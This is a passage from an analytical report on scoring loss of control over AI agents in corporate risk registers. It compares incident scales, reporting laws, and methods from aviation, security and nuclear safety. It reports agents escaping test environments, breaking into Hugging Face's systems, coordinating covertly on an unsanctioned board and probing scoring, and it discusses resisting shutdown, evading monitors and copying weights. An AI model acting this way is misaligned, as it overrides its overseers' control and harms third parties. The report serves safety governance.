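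These scores come closest to measuring control by itself. An agent that escaped from a secure test environment and then did nothing would score higher for overreach than one that stayed within its permissions and deleted a valuable database, although only the deletion did any damage. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But METR relies mainly on public reports and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

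The same act can count on both axes. An agent that deletes the log of its own actions may have both circumvented a safeguard, which is overreach, and erased evidence, which is deception. METR plots the two scores on a chart without adding them, so the overlap isn't a problem there. A company that added them would have to decide whether to count the deletion once or twice.

METR's tiers rate how far an agent got past oversight. They also don't follow Gomez's proposal to score loss of control as a harm in its own right, because someone would still have to judge how bad it was for the people concerned.

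Huang and colleagues, by contrast, combine control and the ability to do harm in a single score, the product of motive, capability and evasion. In an invented example with scales from 0 to 1, two models both score 0.5 for motive. The first scores 0.8 for capability and 0.2 for evasion, and the second scores 0.2 for capability and 0.8 for evasion. Both get an overall score of 0.08, although the first is dangerous but easy to catch and the second is fairly harmless but hard to catch. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that very different models can have similar overall scores, and they also report the three parts separately.

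Even the evasion part averages five different abilities, which range from noticing that monitoring exists to sabotaging it. The tested models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation and only 0.21 for sabotage. A model can therefore raise its evasion score a good deal by recognising that people are watching it, which takes no control away from anyone.

### Laws on reporting incidents

Laws that require companies to report incidents mostly use thresholds. An incident is either reportable or not, so there is no total score that counting a harm twice could inflate. But if a company copies a legal threshold into its severity scale, it matters whether that threshold is based on loss of control or on damage.

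California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody could stop a model for a month and it caused $100 million of damage without hurting anyone, the incident would not qualify on this ground.

Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if it does so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply to tests designed to provoke such deception. No damage has to occur, but the rule still depends on potential damage, because catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

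SB 53 therefore counts loss of control only when it causes injury, and counts deception only because of the harm it may lead to. That may suit a law meant to alert officials to danger, but it makes the definition a poor basis for a severity scale. A company that adopted it would score nine days without control at zero unless somebody got hurt. If the company gave one point for loss of control that causes injury and another for deception, it might also count an injury twice, first as a risk revealed by the deception and again when the injury happened.

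The EU Code of Practice has different rules for assessing risks and for reporting incidents. Loss of control is one of the systemic risks that developers must assess, and the Code's definition of it requires no damage. The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend mainly on damage:

| What happened | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
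| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside system | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines probably reflect urgency, because a cybersecurity breach may still be spreading when the developer discovers it. They do not rank severity, since a death is no less serious than a breach.

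The rule on cybersecurity breaches comes closest to covering loss of control that has not yet caused damage. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behavior, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a model copies its weights to a server the developer cannot reach, the developer can no longer reliably shut down every copy, even if the new one has done nothing yet. Most other losses of control would be reportable only if they caused damage. For example, an agent that resisted shutdown for nine days while running the company's services without error would not fit any row of the table.

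The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, takes the opposite approach. According to IST's summary, the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that deviates from established rules, operates beyond its intended scope or subverts shutdown mechanisms. Only the last item on the list, unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, mentions harm. The definition keeps control separate from damage, but it is so broad that it could cover an agent that edited one file without permission. A company could use it to decide which incidents to look at, but would need another way to rate their severity.

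### One incident on every scale

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and reached a production database before Hugging Face contained them. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

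IST has publicly rated the break-in level 2 on its own scale. This single rating also covers two other sets of incidents. In one, Anthropic's Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations during evaluations. In the other, agents took unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. IST chose level 2 because the behaviour had moved from testing to real systems and because all the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

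IST's own criteria seem to support a level higher than 2. IST links the Hugging Face break-in to two indicators, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and one criterion for level 3 is two indicators in the same system or context. It finds three indicators in the most serious UK case, which is a criterion for level 4. IST could answer that the behaviour began in tests, or that an incident must meet several criteria to reach a level. The criteria leave this open, so level 2 is not clearly wrong, but two companies applying the same scale to the same break-in could reasonably disagree by a level or more.

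Scoring the break-in on the other scales also takes some interpretation. On the Apollo graph, it would have to cost about $1.4 billion to count as more than a Deviation, which seems very unlikely. On the survey's scale, the level would depend on the cost of the response and on whose data the agents could reach. A cost above $1 million would make the break-in Substantial.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tell their model to cap the scheming score at 5 for behaviour in a research evaluation, unless the finding is exceptional. The break-in began in an evaluation but targeted a real company. A rater who applied the cap would give it a 5, while one who considered it exceptional could justify an 8, because the agents acted strategically and left detailed evidence. The harm score is easier to assign because Hugging Face needed a specialised, non-routine response, which fits level 3 out of 6.

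The agents clearly got past routine security, so they belong in at least that tier on METR's overreach axis. Deception is harder to score because it depends on what the agents did to hide their communication. The message board shows that they communicated in a way nobody had approved.

Under SB 53, the break-in would be reportable as loss of control only if it caused death or injury, and IST's account mentions neither. Whether it was reportable as deception depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than Hugging Face, and on how much they raised the risk of catastrophe. Under the EU Code, it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days, if the rules apply to models in internal testing.

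In the table, "author" marks a result that comes from applying the published wording to the public facts. The organisation behind the scale or law has not endorsed the result.

| Scale or law | Treatment of control and damage | Result for the break-in | Whose rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker | Damage only | Above Negligible in at least one category | Author |
| Saeri and colleagues | Damage only, highest level counts | Substantial if the cost passed $1 million | Author |
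| Stix and colleagues | Control in the definition of persistence, but only cost in the scores | Deviation | Author |
| IST | Merged at the upper levels | Level 2 | IST |
| IST, literal reading | Merged at the upper levels | Level 3 if two indicators are enough | Author |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues, scheming | Evidence of behaviour, with some room for harm | 5 with the cap, up to 8 without it | Author |
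| Shaffer Shane and colleagues, harm | Damage only | 3 out of 6 | Author |
| METR | Control only | Overreach at least past routine security; deception unclear | Author |
| Huang and colleagues | Merged by multiplication | None, because the score rates models and test scenarios | Not applicable |
| SB 53, loss of control | Merged, injury required | Not reportable without death or injury | Author |
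| SB 53, deception | Deception counts as a sign of later damage | Arguable | Author |
| EU Code, incident reports | Mostly damage, plus cybersecurity breaches | Probably reportable within five days | Author |

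## Designing the register so that the two components stay apart

No published scale gives separate figures for losing control and for the damage that follows, so the cloud company has to design its own register entries. It could score only the outcomes of losing control, give the loss and its effects separate fields, list every complete outcome and value each one once, or word the scoring questions so that people consider one component at a time. The precedents for these designs come mostly from aviation, software security and survey research, so the company has to adapt them.

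### Scoring only the outcomes

Bow-tie analysis draws a risk with causes on the left, one event in the middle and consequences on the right. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Top event* defines the middle event, called the top event, as the point at which people lose control of a hazard. In the Authority's example, a driver loses control of a car on a busy motorway. The car has not hit anything yet, and a collision would be one of the consequences.

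"Hazard" has a different meaning here than in STPA, where it is already a dangerous state. DASA's *Chapter 14 Annex D*, guidance from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, tells analysts to describe the hazard as a normal activity that people still control. The cloud company would fill in its bow-tie like this:

1. Describe the hazard: an AI agent manages the cloud services.
2. Name the top event: nobody can stop or redirect the agent.
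3. On the left, list possible causes, such as an update that disables the off switch, and the controls that could prevent them, such as a weekly test of the switch.
4. On the right, list the damage that could follow, here a major outage, and the controls that could prevent or limit it, such as a backup supplier.
5. Give a severity to the damage only.

The row gets a severity of 10 units, which is the added outage damage. Loss of control is not scored, so fear of an outage cannot inflate its score.

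The company still has to check that every consequence on the right side of the bow-tie diagram is damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* includes a bow-tie whose top event is a human losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Its consequences are the AI pursuing its own goals, the AI acquiring new resources, and a global catastrophic impact. Only the last is clearly damage, and the other two may be steps towards it. An assessor who gave each of the three a severity score could count one catastrophe three times.

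The choice of top event, which goes in the middle of the bow-tie, also affects whether outages are counted twice. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers of AI agents drew bow-ties for risks they had tried to reduce, each with the chosen risk in the middle. If the cloud company put the outage in the middle, loss of control would become one of the outage's causes. This works unless the company also draws a bow-tie for loss of control and adds the two together, which would count some outages twice.

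DASA also requires controls to be independent of the top event. For example, a system that runs on engine power offers no protection against engine failure. Similarly, a backup supplier would do little to lower the 11% chance of an outage if the agent that nobody can stop also decides when to switch suppliers.

### Scoring how near an accident came

Aviation regulators apply the same principle to past incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) established the European Risk Classification Scheme, which rates the safety risk of an incident "and not its actual outcome". The assessor identifies the worst accident the incident could likely have led to, then judges how close the incident came to that accident.

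Suppose two airliners with 150 passengers each are on course to collide, and an alarm prompts the pilots to turn away in time. A collision could have killed more than 100 people, so the incident gets the highest severity letter, X. To score how close the incident came to an accident, *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020), the annex to the regulation, lists eight barriers against accidents, with weights from 1 to 5. The assessor adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the accident to the weights of any barriers that remained. Here the alarm has a weight of 3, and the two remaining barriers, a last-moment recovery and a final category that includes luck, have a weight of 1 each. The sum of 5 converts to a barrier score of 3, so the incident is rated X3, which is worth 1,000 points.

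If the alarm had failed and the pilots had swerved at the last moment, the sum would be at most 2 and the event would be rated X1, which scores 100,000 points. A collision would be rated X0, which scores a million. Near misses and crashes are rated on the same scale, so nobody needs to add a score for the near miss to a score for the crash.

All of these points come from the possible accident, so an incident with no likelihood of an accident scores zero, however little control the pilots had. If the cloud company applied this rule to nine days on which an outage was impossible, it would enter zero, even though the people concerned would give up 4 units to avoid those days.

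The scheme would also be hard to copy in detail, because nobody has comparable weights for the safeguards around an AI agent. In the scheme, adding 2 to the sum of the weights usually divides the points by ten. An agent that gets past one safeguard may also be more likely to get past the next. The company would do better to estimate the chance of an outage directly, as it did with the 11%.

Scoring only outcomes therefore omits the intrinsic component, but the company can add back the missing 4 units by listing the loss of control itself as an outcome. DASA suggests describing a consequence as some damage "due to" some event, so the entry could read "nine days without a say over our own servers, due to loss of control of the agent". This outcome always accompanies the top event, so its probability given that event is 100%.

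Aviation guidance discourages this. DASA says that the top event "should not be the consequence or outcome", and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Consequences* says there is no value in listing "nothing happens" on the right of the diagram, because people who manage the worst outcome usually manage the lesser ones too. The Authority's reasoning does not hold for the intrinsic component. A backup supplier could prevent every outage and still leave the company just as unable to direct its agent. Only regaining control sooner would reduce that harm, so the harm needs its own line.

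### Separate fields for the loss and its effects

Another option is to give every row two severity fields. Security teams do something similar when they rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security teams, owns CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023.

Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst decides where the vulnerable system ends, then rates three kinds of harm inside that boundary as none, low or high: exposure of information, unauthorized changes to it, and loss of service. The analyst also rates the same three harms to other systems, which FIRST calls subsequent systems. If an attacker inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, can delete files on the real computer, the analyst records harm in both sets of ratings.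 If the harm stays inside the vulnerable system, the analyst enters "none" for the subsequent systems.

The previous version, 3.1, had a single set of three impact ratings and a metric called Scope, which recorded whether the harm had spread beyond the vulnerable system. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* shows that analysts used a different formula when the harm had spread. Scope did not record how much of the harm fell inside the vulnerable system and how much fell outside it. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming*, people found Scope confusing and hard to measure, and Rapid7 (2023) describes it as "often criticized and misused". A register with one severity field and a tick box for "includes consequences" would have the same weakness, because a reader could not tell how much to subtract from the number for consequences.

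The cloud company's two fields would look like this:

| Field | What belongs in it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | What people would give up to avoid the nine days if no damage followed | 4 units |
| Effects | Added damage over the following year, including distress and the cost of regaining control | 10 units |

The company cannot copy FIRST's boundary, because CVSS separates harms by where they occur. Suppose the agent corrupts its own settings during the nine days and engineers spend $2 million rebuilding it. CVSS would classify that as harm to the vulnerable system, but in the company's register it belongs under effects, because the damage followed the loss of control.

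Some of FIRST's other rules are more useful. Under one of them, analysts count only what an attack adds. If an attacker could already read a system's data and a flaw also lets them change it, the analyst scores only the ability to change it. The company does the same when it subtracts the outages it would have had anyway. But when a partial harm becomes a total one, FIRST scores the final level instead of the increase. The company should not adopt that part of the rule, because it would be equivalent to entering 11 units instead of 10.

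FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) also limits how far analysts may follow a chain of consequences. In one example, a flaw makes a web server reveal its administrator's password to a remote attacker. The analyst scores only the leaked password, unless there is reason to think the attacker has somewhere to use it. An assessor at the cloud company could likewise leave data deletion out of the effects field if the agent has no permission to delete anything. Where the evidence is less clear, the company can enter a probability, while a CVSS analyst has to include the harm or leave it out.

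The user guide also works through 11 borderline cases. When a web server crashes, for instance, the effect on its users does not count as harm to a subsequent system. The company could write a similar list for its assessors. Engineers' lost sleep, for example, would go under effects. If the agent moved jobs to servers that nobody chose and everything kept working, that would go under loss.

Finally, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the individual ratings with it. CVSS has about 15 million combinations of ratings but only 101 possible scores, so very different flaws can share a score. The company should likewise show "4 + 10" next to its 14. A reviewer who later finds that scorers included 8 units of feared outages in the loss field can then correct that field without guessing what the total contained.

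Separate fields remind assessors to consider both components and make mistakes easier to find, but they do not prevent the most likely mistake. An assessor who cannot think about an unstoppable agent without picturing an outage may still enter 12 under loss and 10 under effects, counting the outage in both.

### Listing complete outcomes

The company can list every possible end state for the year and value each one as a whole, rather than scoring components. Each end state excludes all the others.

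An event tree helps produce the list. The analyst starts with one event and asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through the answers leads to one outcome. In an example from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a developer releases a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The questions are whether anyone adapts it for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attacks compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid.

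The cloud company needs only two questions: whether it lost control of the agent, and whether it had a major outage. It would proceed as follows:

1. Write down the four combinations of answers.
2. Find the probability of each. For example, the chance of losing control and then having an outage is 0.02 × 0.11 = 0.0022.
3. Value each combination once, as a complete outcome.
4. Multiply each probability by its value and add the results.

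| End state | Probability | Value in units | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control kept, no outage | 0.9702 | 0 | 0 |
| Control kept, outage | 0.0098 | 100 | 0.9800 |
| Control lost, no outage | 0.0178 | 4 | 0.0712 |
| Control lost, outage | 0.0022 | 104 | 0.2288 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.28 |

The probabilities sum to 1, which confirms that the list is complete and has no overlaps. Each outage falls in exactly one end state, so the company counts it once. The expected harm is therefore the correct total of 1.28 units a year, instead of the 1.48 that came from adding separate rows.

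The company can also recover the severity of losing control from the table. In years when it loses control, the average harm is (0.0712 + 0.2288) / 0.02 = 15 units. In years when it keeps control, the average is 0.98 / 0.98 = 1 unit, so the severity of losing control is 14 units.

Scoring end states also makes it easy to account for harms that are worse together. If being helpless during an outage adds 6 units, the company only has to change the 104 to 110. The total then rises to about 1.29, and the severity of losing control rises to 14.66.

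The main disadvantage is that the list doubles in length with every added question. Adding questions about data leaks, deleted data and runaway bills brings it to 32 end states, and ten questions would produce 1,024. Few people could give considered values to that many outcomes. The company could use the design only for its few largest risks, or group end states that differ only in minor damage.

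An end state also has to be final. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, by Bouke (2026), sorts each attempt at a task into one of four mutually exclusive outcomes: the agent completes the task as approved, stops safely, "escapes" by causing an effect outside its permitted scope, or carries on. If a safeguard blocks an attempt to leave that scope, the outcome counts as carrying on.

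Bouke's model ends each sequence at an escape. In one incident Bouke describes, an Anthropic research model broke into an outside computer, realised that the computer had nothing to do with its task, and stopped. Bouke's model counts this as an escape and does not record that the agent stopped. A severity score needs that information, because an agent that stops after a minute usually does less damage than one that continues for nine days. An escape is also not always a loss of control, since people may still be able to switch the agent off. The company would have to extend each sequence until it was clear whether control was lost and what damage followed.

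Published tests often don't provide the probabilities for such a list. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of AI agents. Researchers recorded effects outside the agent's scope or violations of the task's rules in 87 of them, but treated safe stopping as a full outcome in only 26, and did both in only 20. In 79, they did not distinguish agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed. A company relying on those results could not tell how many "failures" were agents that had properly stopped and how many were agents that might have escaped with more attempts.

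The chance of escape depends heavily on the number of attempts. In one of Bouke's examples, an agent has a 1% chance of completing its task and a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt. Its chance of escaping is 9.2% within ten attempts and 50% with unlimited attempts. A company that took its 2% from a short test might badly underestimate the risk from an agent that works all year.

### Asking about the loss without the damage

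Whether the company uses two fields or end states, somebody has to supply the 4 units. The simplest approach is to ask people how bad losing control would be if they knew that no damage would follow, and to ask about the damage separately. The question for the intrinsic component could read:

> Suppose that for nine days nobody at the company could stop or redirect the agent, and that staff learned this only afterwards. A review had already shown that during this time the services could not fail and no data could leak or disappear. What is the most the company should have been willing to pay to avoid those nine days?

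The review rules out damage and, because it took place beforehand, the risk of damage too. If people were told only that no outage had happened, those who consider exposure to risk a harm might include it in their answer. Staff learn about the nine days afterwards so that the answer leaves out their distress at the time. Asking for an amount of money puts the answer in the same units as the outage.

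Engineers who know the services can answer the other questions:

- How likely is a major outage in the year after nine days without control?
- How likely is one in an otherwise identical year with control intact?
- How much would it cost?

Scorers should know before they start that someone else will score the damage separately. Otherwise, a scorer who thinks outages matter and sees only the question about loss of control may count outages in that answer because there is nowhere else to record them.

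People may still be unable to ignore the damage. A review that rules out every outage is hard to believe, and someone who doubts it may allow for some damage without noticing. Survey researchers face a similar problem when respondents fill in facts they weren't given. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), respondents read descriptions of hypothetical candidates for mayor and, for one question, guessed a candidate's party. A respondent who likes a candidate's background may be reacting to the party they think it suggests.

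The company could use the same idea with two groups of staff. One group scores the nine days without hearing anything about outages, then guesses how likely an outage was. The other group answers the question above, then makes the same guess. If the first group averages 12 units and the second averages 4, about 8 units of the first group's score came from damage they expected. If people in the second group still put the chance of an outage at 5%, they did not accept the question's premise, and their 4 units are probably too high.

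An ordinary attention check would not detect this, because someone can read every word of the company's question and still not believe that the services were safe. The survey about mayors included such a check, which told respondents to select the second of several options, and only 1.3% failed it.

### Changing the cost of an outage

A stronger check is to vary the stated cost of an outage and see whether the intrinsic score changes. If people know that no outage will happen, its cost should not affect their answer.

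The company can do this with vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical situations. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) explains that vignettes let researchers vary chosen features systematically and ask about situations that would be too complicated or unethical to create. The company would give different scorers the same account of the nine days, changing only whether an outage would have cost 50, 100 or 200 units. It should show each scorer only one version, because someone who sees all three may repeat the same figure to look consistent.

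Suppose the average answers are:

| Stated cost of an outage | Average score for losing control |
|---|---|
| 50 units | 8 units |
| 100 units | 12 units |
| 200 units | 20 units |

The score rises by 0.08 units for every unit of outage cost, as if the scorers still expected an 8% chance of an outage. Extending the line back to a cost of zero gives a score of 4 units, which is a reasonable estimate of the intrinsic component if the line stays straight. If all three averages were about 4, the company could use that figure with more confidence.

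A score can also change for reasons unrelated to fear of damage. An agent whose failure would cost 200 units sounds more important than one whose failure would cost 50, and people may care more about having a say over important systems. To avoid this, the company could keep the services the same in every version and change only how much of the cost its insurance would cover. People may also give a higher score because they have just read a larger number. To test for this, another group could read versions in which an irrelevant amount changes, such as the price of the company's headquarters. If their scores also rise, the numbers are affecting the answers.

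An unchanged score is not conclusive either, because scorers may have ignored the stated cost or may fear something the question did not vary, such as damage to the company's reputation. The company could repeat the check with the other kinds of damage that scorers mention.

Most registers also have too few scorers to run this check. Suppose individual answers typically differ from the average by about 6 units. With five people per version, chance would typically shift the gap between two averages by almost 4 units, which is as large as the real difference between the first two rows of the table. With 50 people per version, the shift would be about 1.2 units. A large company could run the check as a staff survey. A company with five scorers would learn more by asking each of them what they pictured happening during the nine days.

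## Rules for weighting and combining the two scores

The cloud company's scores are 4 units for the loss of control itself and 10 for the added outage damage. It needs a combination rule, a formula that turns the two scores into one severity. The choice of rule matters most when it changes which of two risks ranks higher. Suppose another row in the register covers a leak of customers' payment data with the engineers fully in control of the agent. The leak has an intrinsic component of 0 and an expected damage of 12 units, and each risk has a 2% chance of happening in a year.

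A good rule should meet four demands:

- No harm counts twice.
- No real harm disappears from the total.
- Splitting one entry into several does not change the total.
- Every weight has a stated meaning.

Splitting a harm into several entries shouldn't change the severity, because assessors can describe the same harm in more or less detail. The company could enter its 10 units of outage damage as one line, or as 6 units of lost revenue and 4 of repairs.

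### What exists for AI

No published scheme seems to weight the loss of control itself against the damage that follows. The score by Huang and colleagues, which multiplies motive, capability and evasion, comes closest, but it should count towards likelihood. *The Loss of Control Playbook* plots severity against persistence and gives neither a weight.

Two other formulas cover AI risk in general. *CORTEX* (2025) scores the risks of AI systems in use with a weighted sum of six terms, whose weights add up to 1. The first term combines likelihood and impact on a curve that rises steeply when both are high, and the other five are separate factors. Organisations can keep the default weights or choose their own, so a weight of 0.2 may reflect expert judgment in one company and a regulatory requirement in another.

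*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for assessing models under the EU Code of Practice, uses a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is a model's safety score, c is a measure of its capability, and w is a weight set by the user. A higher combined score is better. Suppose one model scores 90 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 70 and 40. With w at 0, only safety counts, and the first model leads by 90 to 70. With w at 1, only capability counts, subtracted from 100, and the first model trails by 40 to 60. The order changes at a weight of about 0.38, so a user who sets the weight without a reason picks the winner arbitrarily.

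The rules below are therefore carried over from decision analysis, from other industries or from AI scores with a different purpose.

### Adding the scores

The plain sum gives the loss of control 4 + 10 = 14 units and the leak 0 + 12 = 12. The scores can be added because both are in units of $1 million. The sum includes every harm, and it stays at 14 if the outage is split into lost revenue and repairs. But it doesn't remove duplicates, so an intrinsic score of 12 that includes feared outages still produces a total of 22.

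A weighted sum multiplies the intrinsic component by a weight w and the consequence component by 1 − w. The two totals are:

- loss of control: 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w
- data leak: 12(1 − w) = 12 − 12w

The two totals are equal when w is one third. The loss of control ranks first when w is higher, and the leak ranks first when it is lower. When w is one fifth, for example, the loss of control totals 8.8 and the leak totals 9.6.

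A weight of one fifth on the loss-of-control score is hard to justify when both scores are already in money, because it makes a dollar of outage damage count four times as much as a dollar of harm from losing control. The 4 units already include a judgment about how much control matters compared with other things money can buy, and the lower weight overrides that judgment. If the company thinks its scorers exaggerated, it should lower the 4 and record why. Unequal weights make sense when the scores are in different units, such as days without control and dollars of damage, because the weights then convert one unit into the other.

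### Taking the highest score or multiplying

Saeri and colleagues told the experts in their survey to use the highest level of harm that applied. Under that rule, the loss of control scores 10 units and the leak scores 12. The rule avoids double counting only by discarding the intrinsic component, which could rise from 4 to 9 without changing the severity. It also fails when one harm is listed as two, because splitting the outage into 6 units of lost revenue and 4 of repairs lowers the highest score from 10 to 6.

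A compromise is to count the highest score in full and add half of each other score. The loss of control then scores 10 + 2 = 12, level with the leak. Splitting still changes the result, because 6 for revenue plus half of each 4 makes 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, which puts the loss of control behind the leak. There is also no particular reason to use a half, which reflects a guess that the scores overlap and is applied whether or not they do.

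Multiplying the two scores gives 4 × 10 = 40 for the loss of control and 0 × 12 = 0 for the leak. Damage that occurs under full control always scores zero, even if a leak costs $1 billion. A weighted geometric mean has the same problem at any weight strictly between 0 and 1, because one factor is still zero.

Huang and colleagues have a good reason to multiply. On their account, the risk of loss of control should be low unless a model has misaligned motives, the capability to act on them and some means of evading monitoring. The parts of a severity score don't depend on each other in this way. An outage costs $100 million even if nobody minds losing control, and people can mind losing control in a year without an outage. Multiplication is appropriate when harm requires several things together, as when the company multiplies severity by likelihood.

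### Discounting an overlap

An overlap discount removes the part of a score that duplicates another. Two thirds of the company's inflated score of 12 reflects fear of an outage, so the discounted total is 12 × (1 − 2/3) + 10 = 14. This total is correct only because the example stipulates the two-thirds share. A discount of one half would give 16, and a discount of five sixths would give 12, the same total as the leak.

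The company could estimate the discount with the two-group check, but that check would also produce the clean score of 4, so the company would no longer need a discount. A discount is useful mainly when a company has many old scores and can redo only a few. It might rescore five AI systems, find that the new scores average a third of the old ones, and cut the remaining old scores by two thirds.

Applying the same cut to all the old scores assumes that fear of damage inflated them by the same proportion. Suppose a system that decides who receives welfare benefits has an old score of 40 units, none of which came from fear of damage. The cut would reduce the score to about 13, removing almost 27 units of real harm. The company should choose its sample from the same kind of systems as those whose scores it plans to correct.

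### Putting loss of control first

A veto ranks any loss of control above any other harm, however much damage each causes. Damage affects the order only among risks with the same loss-of-control score, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter.

The argument for a veto is that people need control to correct their other mistakes, including mistakes in the register. When a loss could be permanent, forecasts of the damage are mostly guesswork. A manager who wants to deploy a profitable system could also understate the damage until the total looks acceptable, but this would not override a veto.

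The case against giving loss of control unlimited priority over other damage is that losses of control vary widely in severity. Under a broad definition, nine harmless days without an off switch would rank above a leak that ruined thousands of customers. The company would have to spend money on reducing a one-in-a-million chance of such days before spending anything on the leak. The argument about correcting mistakes concerns what control is useful for, which the consequence component already measures. It supports a high estimate of later damage, but not unlimited priority.

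Some people would still refuse to trade control for money. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) discusses "protected values", which people will not trade against other values, especially economic ones. It cites research suggesting that people who hold such values are probably less sensitive to consequences. A scorer who refuses to put a price on nine days without control may also refuse to put one on nine minutes, so the company can't learn from the refusal how bad either would be.

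A veto works better as a limit on what the company will deploy. The company could refuse to run any agent whose chance of permanently escaping control exceeds a set limit, then use the plain sum to rank the remaining risks. Managers could still argue over whether an agent is under the limit, but a brief failure of the off switch would no longer outrank everything else.

| Rule | Loss of control | Data leak | Demands it fails |
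|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 14 | 12 | None, if the scores don't overlap |
| Weighted sum, intrinsic weight one fifth | 8.8 | 9.6 | Stated meaning, unless the company can explain the fifth |
| Highest score | 10 | 12 | Harm disappears; splitting changes the total |
| Highest score plus half the rest | 12 | 12 | Part of the harm disappears; splitting changes the total; the half has no stated meaning |
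| Product | 40 | 0 | Harm disappears; splitting changes the total |
| Overlap discount, starting from 12 and 10 | 14 | 12 | None, if the discount is right |
| Veto | Ranks first | Ranks second | Damage drops out of the comparison |

### The nuclear event scale

The nuclear industry has long had to rate events in which safeguards failed but nobody was harmed. Its International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) takes the highest of several ratings and limits the rating a failed safeguard can receive. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event was. According to the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), it has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents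 and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. An event that kills one person through radiation is rated at level 4, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is rated at level 5, and Chernobyl is rated at level 7.

Assessors consider an event in up to three areas:

- **People and the environment:** the radiation that people received, or the amount of radioactive material that escaped.
- **Barriers and controls at the facility:** serious failures on the site, such as a reactor core that melts but stays inside its containment.
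- **Defence in depth:** safeguards that did not work as intended, mostly in events with no actual consequences.

Raters score the event in each area that applies, and the highest rating becomes the event's level. If an event reaches level 2 for defence in depth and level 4 for its effect on people, it is a level 4 event. The failed safeguards add nothing to the final level, so the same danger cannot count both as a failure and as an injury.

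The designers included defence in depth because most events cause no harm. If assessors rated only actual consequences, nearly all of these events would be at level 0, and the scale could not distinguish a minor equipment fault from a narrow escape. But the designers capped events that only weakened safeguards at level 3, because such events make an accident more likely without causing one. Such an event can reach level 3 only if the failure of every safeguard could lead to an accident at level 5 or above. The cap is lower for less dangerous activities, such as transporting small medical sources. Within these limits, assessors can raise a rating by one level for problems such as a poor safety culture or a single cause that disabled several safeguards.

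On a similar scale for AI, an incident in which an agent was out of control for nine days but there was no outage would get a low rating for weakened safeguards. The highest possible rating would depend on how much damage the agent could have done if every other safeguard had also failed. It would be lower for a customer service agent with no access to the servers than for an agent that runs a power grid.

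An AI scale could copy this link between the ceiling and the possible damage. It could also copy how INES keeps a good emergency response from lowering an accident's rating. INES rates accidents mainly by how much radioactive material escaped, since a prompt evacuation can keep people's doses small even after a very serious release. An AI company could similarly record what an agent did and which systems it reached, so that a lucky repair wouldn't make the incident look trivial. Under INES, countries can also publish a provisional rating quickly and revise it once they know more, and the form they share with one another records the reasons for the rating.

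The analogy fails in several places. Like the European aviation scheme, INES counts a weakened safeguard only because it makes an accident more likely, so it would not count the company's 4 units. Adding a criterion for the intrinsic component would only partly solve this, because under the highest-rating rule that criterion would have no effect whenever the damage rated higher.

The ceiling also suits events that are over. If safeguards failed last month and no accident followed, level 3 may describe the event well. But a register rates events that have not happened yet and could still lead to an accident. Because each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, a 1% chance of a level 7 accident has about the same expected harm as a level 5 accident. A ceiling of level 3 would make that risk look about a hundred times smaller than it is. With an AI system that nobody can stop, the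 danger may persist for months after the incident, so even an incident log might record "no consequences" too soon.

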